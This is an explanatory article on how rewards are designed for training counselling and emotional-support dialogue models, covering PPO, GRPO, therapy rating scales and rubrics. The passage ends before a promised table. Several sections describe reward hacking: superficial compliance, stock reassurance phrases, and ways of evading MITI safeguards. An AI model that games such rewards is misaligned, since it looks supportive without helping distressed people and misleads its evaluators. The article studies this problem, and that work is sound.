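# Training dialogue models on psychological criteria: written rewards compared with learned reward models

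## Reinforcement learning for dialogue and where its reward comes from

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train language models meant to comfort, counsel or coach people. The model produces many replies and receives a number, called the reward, for each. Training then adjusts the model so that replies with high rewards become more likely. For a mathematics problem, a program can compute the reward by checking the final answer. A reply to someone in distress can't be checked this way, so developers must choose another source for the reward. They can use written criteria, the reactions of a simulated client, or a model that has learned which replies people prefer.

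Suppose a person writes: "My best friend of fifteen years had a birthday party and didn't invite me. I found out from the photos. She has obviously been pretending to like me all along, so I told her what I think of her." One reply is soothing: "I'm so sorry. That must have hurt a lot, and anyone would feel the same. You deserve friends who treat you better than this." Another accepts the hurt but gently questions the person's interpretation: "Finding out from photos sounds really painful. You've concluded that she was pretending for fifteen years. Can you think of anything else that might explain the party?" Which reply should score higher?

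A therapist who practises cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured way to examine and test unhelpful thoughts, would have reason to favour the question. CBT therapists call quick, unexamined interpretations like this automatic thoughts, and working with them is central to the method. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assembled 13,893 counselling prompts from CBT cases, and work on automatic thoughts was the most common strategy among them, at 28.6 percent.

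But someone who saw the photos an hour ago may not be ready for a question. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single user may need reassurance first, understanding later and practical guidance after that, so the better reply depends partly on when it is given. People also disagree about replies on much less delicate subjects. The labellers who compared replies for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), but training still requires a number for each reply.

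### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible reply to a message. In each round of training, the policy receives a message and samples one or more replies, and a scorer gives each reply a reward. An algorithm then calculates each reply's advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than expected. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The next round starts from the updated policy.

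In the standard setup, an episode is one message and one reply, but support conversations run longer. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) let the policy talk with a simulated client for up to ten turns and gave one reward for the whole conversation.

Developers usually start from a model that already writes well, and they do not want it to give that up in pursuit of reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual objective, which for a message *x* and a reply *y* comes to:

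$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of the replies that the policy π produces. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, π_ref. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

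$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability. It grows large when the policy gives high probability to replies that were very unlikely under the starting model. The coefficient β sets how strongly the divergence is penalised.

The weight of the penalty, β, can strongly affect how often the policy chooses each reply. Suppose the two replies about the party are the only ones possible, the starting model gives each a probability of one half, and the scorer gives the soothing reply 0.8 and the questioning reply 0.6. The policy that maximises the objective then chooses the soothing reply about 60 percent of the time when β is 0.5 and about 98 percent of the time when β is 0.05, even though the scorer's preference is equally mild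 in both cases.

### How PPO and GRPO use the scores

Most of this work uses one of two algorithms, which differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second model, the value model, to predict the reward still to come at each point in a reply. The advantage is roughly the reward received minus the value model's prediction.

PPO also limits how much a single update can change the policy. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it divides the token's probability under the new policy by its probability when it was sampled. Clipping this ratio removes the incentive to push it outside a narrow band, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains. If the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2, making a well-rewarded token more than 1.2 times as likely as before does not increase the training objective any further.

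The value model is typically about as large as the policy, which makes PPO expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps the clipping and drops the value model. GRPO samples a group of replies to the same message and uses the group's own average as the expectation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *r_i* is the reward of reply *i* and *G* is the size of the group. Suppose the policy samples four replies to the message about the party, with a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.22.

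| Reply | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothes | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| Gently questions | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| Lists tips for making new friends | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| Tells the person to forget about it | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

The policy moves strongly towards soothing, slightly towards questioning, and away from the other two. If the scorer swapped the top two scores, the policy would move most strongly towards questioning.

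A reply's advantage depends only on how its score differs from the others in its group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that a reward function that gives most of a group the same score contributes almost nothing to learning, however bad the replies were. Small differences can have a large effect because the formula divides by the spread. Scores of 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77 yield exactly the same four advantages as the scores in the table. Random variation of a hundredth of a point in the scores can therefore affect the policy as much as a real difference between replies.

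Some researchers leave out the division for related reasons. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a support model on four conversations with each of 32 simulated users per step. They used a fixed scale instead, so that a given difference in reward always had the same effect.

In its basic form, GRPO also gives every token of a reply the same advantage. The last sentence of the soothing reply, about deserving better friends, gets as much credit as the first, even if only the first raised the score.

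PPO implementations usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the training loss as a separate term. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's coefficient to 0.04, and Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.01. Lambert observes that many developers now omit the penalty when training models for mathematical reasoning, though most training on human preferences still includes it.

Neither PPO nor GRPO is clearly better for support dialogue. Wang and colleagues trained the same small model with each algorithm and tested it on a benchmark of simulated support conversations, where the untrained model scored 13.3. PPO scored higher when the model wrote out its reasoning before each reply (79.2 to 72.0), but GRPO scored higher without the written reasoning (68.3 to 61.7).

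### Three sources of reward

Written criteria are standards for a good reply that people state before training, in words or in a formula. A rubric is a list of such criteria with weights. It is usually applied by a judge model, which is a language model instructed to grade replies. A rubric for the message about the party might give two points for naming the hurt and two for inviting another explanation, and subtract one for judging the friend. Items from rating scales for therapists can also serve as criteria.

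Rewards computed by a formula are rarer. *MICA* (2026) represents a client's needs for cognitive, affective and proactive empathy as a point in three dimensions and rewards each reply according to how far it moves that point towards zero.

A simulated client is a language model that plays the person seeking support. In *RLVER*, each client has a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 and writes out the thoughts behind the change. The reward is the final score divided by 100. Wang and colleagues call it verifiable because the simulator derives it through explicit reasoning about the client's persona, goals and history. This is a weaker sense of "verifiable" than in mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with the correct one, because a language model still produces the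 score.

A learned reward model is trained on people's preferences instead of stated criteria. People see two replies to the same message and mark the better one, without having to say why. The model learns from many of these preference pairs to give the preferred reply the higher score. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026) trained a reward model this way on pairs of emotional support replies, then used its scores in GRPO.

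Written and learned rewards overlap. A judge model has to apply the written rubric, and it is normally a general chat model that its developers have already tuned on human preferences. If a criterion is that a reply "shows warmth", that earlier training shapes what the judge counts as warm. Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic uses for its Claude models, explicitly combines the two kinds of reward. People write a set of principles, a language model uses them to choose the better reply in each pair, and those choices become the preference data for further training.

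Learned rewards can also reflect written standards. The InstructGPT labellers worked from detailed written instructions, so the reward model trained on their choices learned some of those instructions indirectly. Similarly, a rubric-based reward can reflect a client's reactions. Zhang and colleagues replaced their simulator's emotion score with a judge model's rating of the whole conversation. The judge had no access to the client's profile or the emotion score, but its ratings still correlated with that score at 0.76, probably because the conversation showed the client's reactions.

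The remaining practical difference between written rewards and learned reward models is how easily they can be changed. A developer who finds that a rubric rewards the wrong thing can rewrite a line and check the new scores the same day, while changing a learned reward model requires new preference pairs and another round of training.

### Proxies and reward hacking

All of these rewards are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for what people want. For example, an empathy score at the end of one session might stand in for whether the client copes better a month later. Training can raise that score without changing how well the client copes.

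Reward hacking means raising the proxy without improving what it stands for, or while making it worse. For example, a counselling model might pad its replies with restatements of the client's problem because longer replies score higher. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) lists length and writing style among the features that learned reward models wrongly come to reward because those features often appear in replies that people like.

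According to *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. An empathy score is unlikely to meet this demanding condition.

Lambert describes a common pattern in which the proxy and the true goal improve together at first, then the proxy keeps rising while real quality declines. Unlike an overfitted model, which does well on its training examples but poorly on new ones, a policy that hacks its reward may also score well on new messages, because the measure itself is flawed.

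Superficial compliance, in which a reply appears to meet a standard without actually meeting it, is the form of reward hacking that matters most for psychological criteria. For example, if a rubric asks the counsellor to reflect the client's feelings, a model may begin every reply with "It sounds like you're feeling..." and complete the sentence with the last emotion word the client used.

Wang and colleagues saw something similar in models they trained without written-out reasoning, which tended to settle on safe, generic lines such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone". The same models' benchmark score rose from 13.3 to above 60, so a large measured gain can occur alongside stock phrases.

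### Validation and endorsement

Validation means acknowledging that a person's feelings make sense. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) treats it as one of several support tactics, along with advice and questioning, and gives the example "Everyone has feelings like this". Endorsement means telling a person that their judgement or conduct was right. Zhang and colleagues studied posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly. They counted a reply as endorsing if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and attributed no fault to them.

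Both replies to the message about the party validate the hurt. Only the soothing one comes close to endorsing the person's reading of events, since "You deserve friends who treat you better than this" implies that the friend behaved badly. Neither reply says that the angry message was justified, which would endorse the person's conduct as well.

Judge models can distinguish validating a person's feelings from endorsing their actions. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a human annotator identified 52 replies that were warm and also named a fault of the poster's, and each of two judge models labelled only 7 of them as endorsing. An existing automatic measure of validation, by contrast, counted between 73 and 92 percent of such replies from one family of models as validating. A rubric line that reads only "validates the client" leaves unclear whether a reply should also earn the point for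 agreeing with the client's conduct.

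## How therapists' standards become scorable criteria

Psychotherapy researchers turned vague standards into scores long before anyone used them to train dialogue models. A trial of CBT is weak evidence about CBT if its therapists did not practise it, so researchers wrote scales for rating recorded sessions. They also wrote questionnaires in which clients describe how they see their therapist. Developers can draw on both the scales and the questionnaires when they need written criteria.

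### Five instruments

| Instrument | What it covers | Who gives the scores | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) | A therapist's skill in CBT | Experts, from a recorded session | 11 items, 0 to 6 each |
| Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) | A counsellor's use of motivational interviewing | Trained coders, from about 20 minutes of a recording | Four ratings from 1 to 5, plus counts of behaviours |
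| Working Alliance Inventory (WAI) | The bond between client and therapist, and their agreement on goals and tasks | Usually the client | 36 items, 1 to 7 each |
| Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory | The therapist's empathy, regard, acceptance and genuineness | Usually the client | 64 items, −3 to +3 each |
| EPITOME | Empathy expressed in a written reply | Trained annotators | Three components, 0 to 2 each |

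The CTRS covers general therapeutic skill, the structure of the session and the choice of CBT methods. It includes guided discovery, in which the therapist asks questions that help clients examine their own thoughts. The questioning reply to the message about the party is an attempt at this.

Researchers often report agreement between raters as an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between sessions rather than between raters. In *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*, experts who had practised on the same recordings and met monthly reached an ICC of 0.61 on 15 sessions. They agreed on whether the therapist had reached the usual pass mark of 40 points out of 66 for 93 percent of those sessions. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal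 Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* reports ICCs between 0.51 and 0.74, depending on the session, for a 14-item German version of the scale. The scale may therefore work better for deciding who passes than for ranking sessions of similar quality, which a reward has to do.

Motivational interviewing is a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change. Coders using the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) system rate a counsellor's empathy and partnership with the client. They rate how well the counsellor encourages "change talk", the client's own statements in favour of changing, and avoids dwelling on arguments against it. They also count behaviours such as questions, affirmations and reflections, which restate something the client has said.

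*Primary care nurses' performance in motivational interviewing* reports that coders using an earlier version of the coding system generally needed more than 40 hours of training to agree well. *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings* found so little agreement on the overall ratings that it dropped them and analysed only the counts. Counts are easier to agree on, which also makes them attractive for automatic rewards.

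The WAI measures clients' impressions, so there is usually no second rater whose scores can be compared with theirs. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) quotes typical alliance items such as "We agree on what is important for me to work on". It reports internal consistencies of 0.81 to 0.87 for the WAI and the three other leading alliance questionnaires, meaning that people who agree with one item tend to agree with the rest. But the leading questionnaires share less than half of their variance with one another, so a developer who switches questionnaires also changes the standard the model is trained on.

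Godfrey Barrett-Lennard published his inventory in 1962 to test the psychologist Carl Rogers's theory that clients improve when they experience their therapist as empathic, accepting and genuine. Clients rate how true each statement about the therapist is on a scale with no neutral midpoint.

EPITOME is the only one of the five designed for written messages. Ashish Sharma and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for replies on online peer-support platforms. Annotators score whether a reply expresses warmth or concern, whether it communicates an understanding of the person's feelings and experiences, and whether it explores what the person has not said. Their average agreement, corrected for chance, was about 0.69, where 1 is perfect.

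EPITOME and the MITI define empathy differently. EPITOME gives credit for "I'm so sorry" because it expresses concern. The *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) tells coders not to confuse empathy with warmth, sympathy or support, and reserves the top rating for counsellors who grasp what a client means but has not said. A judge model told only to "rate the empathy of this reply" could apply either definition, and the developer may never learn which.

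### From a construct to a number

To use a therapist's standard as a reward, a developer has to express it as a number. One example from motivational interviewing is the ratio of reflections to questions.

| Step | For this ratio | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The counsellor listens and draws out the client's own reasons for change | |
| Observable behaviour | The counsellor reflects what the client said more often than asking questions | Understanding that the counsellor does not put into words |
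| Scale item | Reflections divided by questions, over about 20 minutes | The order of events, and whether the reflections were accurate |
| Instruction to a judge model | "Label each counsellor turn as containing a reflection, a question, both or neither" | Tone of voice, and the coder's training |
| Number | 2.0 | Everything about the client |

Suppose a client who wants to drink less mentions that his daughter has started counting the bottles. The counsellor answers, "You hate that she feels she has to. What would you like to be different?" A coder records one reflection and one question. Moyers and colleagues distinguish simple reflections, which stay close to the client's words, from complex ones, which add meaning. This reflection is complex, but both kinds count equally towards the ratio of reflections to questions. If the coder counts 20 reflections and 10 questions, the ratio is 2.0.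 The manual classes a ratio of 2.0 as good and 1.0 as fair.

A language model can do the labelling. In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to label counsellors' replies and compared language models with human counsellors. High-quality human sessions had a ratio of 1.28 and low-quality ones 0.34. Two general models given only a description of the task scored about 0.3 because they asked so many questions. Yang and colleagues then trained a separate model to plan each reply, which raised the ratios to 1.13 and 1.17. They did not use the ratio as a reward, so the improvement is better evidence than if they had.

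The losses in the table matter more once the number is used as a reward. If the counsellor says "You're ready to stop for good" and the client replies "I never said that", the statement still counts as a reflection. In the full MITI, a counsellor whose reflections often misinterpret the client gets a low score on a separate empathy rating, but a developer who uses only the ratio loses this safeguard.

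The ratio also doesn't measure timing. Ten questions spread over a session produce the same ratio as ten asked in the last three minutes. A reflection that helps a client notice something new counts the same as one the client has heard in each of the last five sessions. The ratio leaves out the client's side of the conversation too, so a counsellor can reach 2.0 while the client grows steadily less interested in changing. CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2* acknowledges that the code is too brief to measure change talk by the client.

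Scoring one reply at a time creates another problem. Coders may record at most one reflection and one question for each uninterrupted stretch of the counsellor's speech, so a reply that contains a question can have a reflection-to-question ratio of 0 or 1, but never 2. If the reply contains no question, the ratio is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

One fix is to add one to the number of questions before dividing. The questioning reply about the party then scores 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, and the soothing reply scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1 if "That must have hurt a lot" counts as a reflection. A reply with a reflection and no question gets the highest possible score, so training on this reward would teach the policy to stop asking questions. The developer could instead count every reflective sentence, but then the policy could raise its score by repeating a reflection.

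Turning a questionnaire for clients into a scoring criterion can remove the client's own answers. In *Psychotherapy AI Companion with Reinforcement Learning Recommendations and Interpretable Policy Dynamics*, Lin, Cecchi and Bouneffouf (2023) converted the 36 items of the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI) and each turn of recorded therapy sessions into vectors. They used the similarity between a turn and the items as an alliance score, and used that score to reward a system that recommends topics to therapists. No client answers the questionnaire. A client who complains "We never agree on what is important" uses nearly the same words as the item about agreement, so the complaint could easily receive a high alliance score.

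Flückiger and colleagues raise a more basic objection to scoring alliance turn by turn. They argue that a coder can identify a particular statement as empathic, but no single response can represent the alliance, which develops between two people over time. Even a questionnaire item such as "I feel that my therapist appreciates me" may mean something different after therapist and client have worked through something painful than it did in the first session.

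### How well the scores predict outcomes

Even a perfect translation would be only as useful as the original score. Researchers have tested how useful therapists' scores are by correlating them with how much their clients improved. They distinguish adherence (whether therapists used the prescribed methods) from competence (how skilfully they used them).

In the first large meta-analysis, *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, Webb, Derubeis and Barber (2010) concluded that adherence and competence might play little role in whether symptoms change, though they warned that results varied widely between studies. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022) examined 62 studies in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* and found a small link between competence and outcomes, but still no significant link for adherence.

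Measures of the therapeutic relationship predict outcome better. Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome across 295 independent samples totaling about 30,000 clients. In 2018, Elliott and colleagues reported nearly the same correlation between empathy and outcome across 82 samples.

| Score | Meta-analysis | Correlation with outcome | Share of variation in outcomes |
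|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Webb and colleagues | 0.02 (not significant) | under 0.1% |
| Adherence | Power and colleagues | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.4% |
| Competence | Webb and colleagues | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.5% |
| Competence | Power and colleagues | 0.17 | 2.9% |
| Alliance | Flückiger and colleagues | 0.28 | 7.7% |
| Empathy | Elliott and colleagues | 0.28 | 7.8% |

The figures from Power and colleagues in the table come from studies that ignored which clients shared a therapist. In the seven studies that did account for this, the correlation for competence fell to 0.03. One possible reason is that some therapists get better results because of their interpersonal skills and also happen to score well on competence. The seven studies included only 517 clients, however, and Power and colleagues rated the certainty of this result as low.

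The true link might also be stronger than these estimates. Clinical trials select, train and supervise their therapists, so most of them score within a narrow range, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Competence also seems to matter more in some treatments than in others. Power and colleagues found the strongest links in cognitive therapy and in the treatment of anxiety, and a negative link in emotion-focused therapy. *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* found that competence predicted improvement when measured with a 16-item scale written for that treatment and disorder.

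The relationship between therapists' competence and clients' outcomes may not be linear. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* describes a study by Branson and colleagues that found no linear effect of competence on outcomes, although the most competent tenth of therapists had the best results and the least competent tenth the worst. If that pattern holds more widely, a reward that rises steadily with the competence score would mostly reward differences that don't matter to clients. GRPO would make this worse, because it can magnify small differences between middling replies.

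The alliance figure also needs some caution. Alliance has a correlation of 0.22 with outcome when researchers measure it in the first five sessions and 0.30 when they measure it near the end. By then, clients who already feel better may think more highly of their therapist. Several studies found that a better alliance in one session preceded fewer symptoms later, which suggests that improvement alone does not explain the link. But researchers can't test this with an experiment because, as Flückiger and colleagues note, it would be unethical to assign clients to a bad alliance.

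Elliott and colleagues also found that people's perceptions of a therapist's empathy predicted outcomes better than tests of how accurately the therapist read the client. This could mean that feeling understood is what helps. It also raises a concern for training dialogue models, since a model might learn to make people feel understood without understanding them.

### Why a valid measure can be a bad target

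All of these correlations come from therapists who were trying to help their clients rather than to score well. A policy in training is optimized for the score itself, which makes reward hacking possible.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a therapist's score *M* is the sum of a skill *S* that helps clients and a habit *T* that doesn't, such as a fondness for certain phrases:

$$M = S + T$$

If *S* and *T* vary equally and independently among therapists, someone who scores one point above average will, on average, be half a point above average in skill, so a clinic could reasonably use the score to choose whom to hire. But a policy can gain the same point by increasing *T* alone, which does nothing for clients. If *T* is easier to learn than *S*, training will mostly increase *T*.

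Training can also push scores beyond the range anyone has studied. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the expert threshold was 70 percent open questions, as a share of all questions. Human counsellors in high-quality sessions fell short at 52 percent, while GPT-4o exceeded it with only a simple prompt, reaching 92 percent, and a more elaborate system reached 98 percent. Data from human therapists can't show whether a session with 98 percent open questions helps anyone, because hardly any human therapist asks questions that way.

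Moyers and colleagues state that their cut-offs for human therapists, including the ratio of 2.0, rest on expert opinion and lack supporting data. A therapist's trainer can treat such a number as a rough guide and overrule it after listening to the recording, but an optimiser cannot.

The MITI has some safeguards against counsellors who overdo things. Coders usually stop giving credit after a counsellor has repeated an affirmation two or three times. "I am really proud of you" earns no credit, because an affirmation has to refer to something specific about the client. When coders can't decide between two codes, they choose the one that is easier to earn. These rules would improve most rubrics for judge models. But they were written for counsellors with ordinary bad habits, and a policy that tries thousands of replies may find ways around them, for example by attaching one specific detail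 to every compliment. Affirmations must also sound genuine, and coders judge this partly from the counsellor's voice, which they can't do with a text reply.

To validate a score as a training target, researchers would have to train a model on it and check whether the people who talk to that model fare better. This is easier in one respect with dialogue models than with therapists, because researchers could train two versions of a model that differ mainly in their ratio of reflections to questions and assign volunteers to them at random. They can't get a therapist to use exactly twice as many reflections as questions while changing nothing else.

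### Whose standard the score expresses

The CTRS and the MITI reflect clinicians' standards, while the WAI and the Barrett-Lennard inventory record clients' judgements. These can conflict, for example over whether to soothe or question the person who wrote about the party. Research on outcomes gives little basis for choosing between them. In Flückiger and colleagues' data, clients' alliance ratings correlated with outcomes at 0.25, and therapists' and outside observers' ratings each correlated at 0.22.

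Developers also add standards of their own, sometimes without meaning to. MITI coders have to know in advance which change the counsellor is working towards, such as drinking less. Moyers and colleagues warn that the MITI is of limited value when the counsellor doesn't want to steer the client towards a particular goal. The message about the party doesn't state a goal, and the person might want to repair the friendship, end it, or just be heard. A developer who applies the MITI to such messages has to pick a goal or leave the choice to the judge model, and the same reply could score well under one goal and badly under another.

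The counselling benchmark by Zhou and colleagues mixes all three perspectives. Its preferred replies are the counsellor's replies in the original CBT cases. Some of those cases have no real counsellor because they come from a synthetic dataset, whose developers had set rules for what CBT should look like. Language models wrote the worse replies to reproduce 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients have reported, such as feeling judged or not listened to. Three licensed CBT practitioners then judged which reply was better in 200 pairs, and they chose the intended one in 86, 92 and 94 percent of them.

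## Written criteria as the reward

Researchers wrote rewards for open-ended conversation by hand well before today's chat models. In 2019 and 2020, Natasha Jaques, Abdelrhman Saleh and colleagues trained chatbots with psychologically motivated rewards, such as for asking questions and for drawing more positive messages from the other person. In 2021, Ashish Sharma and colleagues, who had created EPITOME, introduced PARTNER, a model that rewrites peer supporters' replies. Its reward was mainly for raising a reply's empathy score, with further terms for fluency and relevance. In 2023, Lin and colleagues used their alliance score as a reward, and Mishra, Priya and Ekbal trained counselling models with rewards for politeness, counselling strategy and empathy. Most of these rewards relied on small classifiers or similarity scores, each built for one quality. In newer systems, developers can give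 a judge model almost any criterion they can put into words, though several of these systems still use formulas.

### Rewards for following a therapy protocol

CBT sessions usually follow a set order, which developers can turn into a reward. Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSAGE*, divided the first session of CBT into eleven stages, from the greeting to the client's feedback. Their policy doesn't write the replies. It chooses one of seven intentions, such as "support", "clarify" or "identify maladaptive cognitions", and a general chat model writes a reply to match. A separate controller starts the next stage when the client's answer meets the current stage's goal or the allotted turns run out. PPO trains the policy on this reward:

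$$R_t=\alpha\,\mathrm{Rel}_t+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{SDC}_t-\lambda T_t$$

Rel is the reply's relevance, SDC is the client's self-disclosure, and *T* is the number of turns spent in the stage so far. By default, α is 0.5 and λ is 0.001.

Relevance is scored with a model that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. The formula adds the probability that the reply follows from the client's message to the probability that the reply implies the stage's goal. "Your friend didn't invite you" follows directly from the message about the party, so the first probability should be high. It would probably be low for a question about what else might explain the missing invitation, because the question doesn't follow from the message, even though a CBT therapist might prefer it.

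The self-disclosure score counts first-person pronouns and mentions of things like family, work and past experiences, so a refusal to disclose, such as "I don't want to talk about my family", scores fairly high.

Also, relevance can contribute twice as much to the reward as self-disclosure, even though an α of 0.5 weights them equally, because relevance is the sum of two probabilities and can reach 2, while self-disclosure can reach only 1. The penalty for a long stage is much smaller, at 0.01 for the tenth turn.

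Zhang, An and colleagues tested the system on clients simulated by a language model, averaging results over 100 sessions. With anxious clients, self-disclosure reached 0.65, compared with 0.49 for the best system without a list of intentions. But a version that picked intentions at random reached 0.61, so most of the gain came from having the list rather than from training. Training had more effect on how fully sessions met the goals of the stages, which scored 0.85 with training and 0.77 with random choice. It also shortened sessions from about 51 counsellor turns to 46.

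The reward includes self-disclosure directly and the stage goals through relevance, so both results partly measure what the policy learned to maximise. The reward did not include the fall in the client's estimated distress. On that measure, an ordinary chat model told to be a supportive counsellor did better with depressed clients (0.93 to 0.79), although the difference was not statistically significant.

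Six mental health experts also reviewed 18 of the conversations. They rated two thirds as resembling real counselling, but complained that some relied too heavily on questions, repeated generic validation or offered solutions too early. More seriously, in a separate safety test, the policy consistently chose to identify maladaptive cognitions when simulated clients disclosed suicidal thoughts or abuse. Referring someone to crisis help was not among its seven intentions, so it could not have learned to do so from any reward. Zhang, An and colleagues warn against using the system with real people in its current form.

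Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clients Stop Following*, reward progress through the session more directly. Their policy is a small language model that chooses among 15 strategies, including reassurance, confrontation and eliciting automatic thoughts, and a larger model writes the reply. They first trained the policy on 2,000 synthetic counselling dialogues based on about 80 cases of client resistance from a CBT manual. They then trained it in conversations with simulated clients who can become defensive or withdraw. The simulator gives an emotion score from 0 to 100 that covers both the client's mood and engagement in the conversation.

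| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The client's emotion score rises | Up to +1, in proportion to the rise |
| The client's emotion score falls | Down to −1, in proportion to the fall |
| The session moves forward a stage | +0.5 |
| The session moves forward while the emotion score is above 70 | +2.5 |
| Each step away from the current stage | −0.1 |

A session that passed through all sixteen stages of this protocol would earn 7.5 points for its fifteen steps forward if the client's score never rose above 70, and 37.5 if it stayed above 70 throughout. This scoring therefore strongly rewards improving the client's mood before moving on. Waiting reduces the total reward little, because training gives later rewards the same weight as earlier ones, although a session can last at most 35 turns.

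This resembles sensible clinical advice to build rapport before doing difficult work. But the threshold means that a step forward earns five times as much at a score of 71 as at 69, though the two-point difference probably means nothing to a client. It also creates an incentive to soothe a client whose low mood the session should address. Qin and colleagues checked the emotion scores with an independent emotion classifier to guard against inflation.

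Four licensed CBT practitioners rated 30 dialogues from each of several models. Reinforcement learning raised their ratings for choosing suitable strategies from 3.27 to 4.23 out of 5, and for progress after resistance from 3.10 to 3.51. A judge model ranked GPT-5.4, a general chat model from OpenAI, above all the trained versions. Qin and colleagues argue that GPT-5.4 did well by avoiding topics that might provoke resistance. But the practitioners didn't rate GPT-5.4 on its own, so their ratings can't show whether the judge overrated it.

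### Rewarding the reasoning behind a reply

In MIThinker, Yang and colleagues' motivational interviewing system, the reward applies to an analysis written before the reply. A three-billion-parameter model describes the client's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and trust in the counsellor, and chooses a strategy such as a complex reflection or an open question. A larger model uses this analysis to write the reply.

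Recordings don't reveal what counsellors were thinking, so Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o reconstruct it. For each reply in 110 good demonstration sessions, GPT-4o wrote analyses that could have led the counsellor to say it. Yang and colleagues checked whether each analysis helped a model produce something closer to the counsellor's actual reply, and had GPT-4o revise those that did not. They ended up with 31,444 analyses, about three quarters of which they used for training. The reward for a new analysis is the sum of three parts:

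$$R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{align}}+R_{\text{reason}}$$

MIThinker's format reward is 1 if the analysis contains every required part and 0 otherwise. Its alignment reward is the share of six items (the five descriptions of the client and the choice of strategy) that match the reference analysis. The last reward comes from a reward model trained on people's preferences, which scores how reasonable the analysis is. A formula then maps that score to a value between 0 and 1. MIThinker's reward is therefore partly learned, because there are no written criteria for what makes an analysis reasonable.

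The format reward probably has little effect after the first phase of training, in which the model copies the reference analyses. Once every analysis in a GRPO group has the right format, they all earn the same point, so the reward doesn't change the advantages. The alignment reward can penalize suitable strategies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that several strategies may suit the same moment, but an analysis that proposes a good question where the original counsellor used a reflection still loses a sixth of a point.

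Most of the improvement came from copying the reference analyses. When Llama generated the replies, this step alone raised the ratio of reflections to questions from 0.32 to 1.04, and reinforcement learning added only 0.09. Reinforcement learning also reduced the share of complex reflections from 76 to 67 percent, which seems worse by the MITI's standards but is closer to the 51 percent that human counsellors reached in good sessions. Counselling experts who rated analyses for 60 situations found no significant difference in quality between MIThinker's analyses and the reconstructed ones.

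### The weighted rubric

The systems above use a few fixed reward terms, but a rubric can contain any number of criteria, and developers can write a different rubric for each message. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn a rubric into a number. In explicit aggregation, a judge model decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and a formula adds up the results. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single overall score. The developer then doesn't have to choose exact weights, but it is harder to tell why a reply scored badly.

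*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula for explicit aggregation:

$$R(x,y)=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0}w_i}\right)$$

*s_i* is 1 if reply *y* to message *x* meets criterion *i* and 0 if not, and *w_i* is the criterion's weight. Criteria that describe behaviour to avoid have negative weights. Dividing by the sum of the positive weights gives a perfect reply a reward of 1, and clipping sets any negative total to 0.

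*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant that gives credit for avoiding unwanted behaviour and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The table applies both formulas to the rubric for the message about the party.

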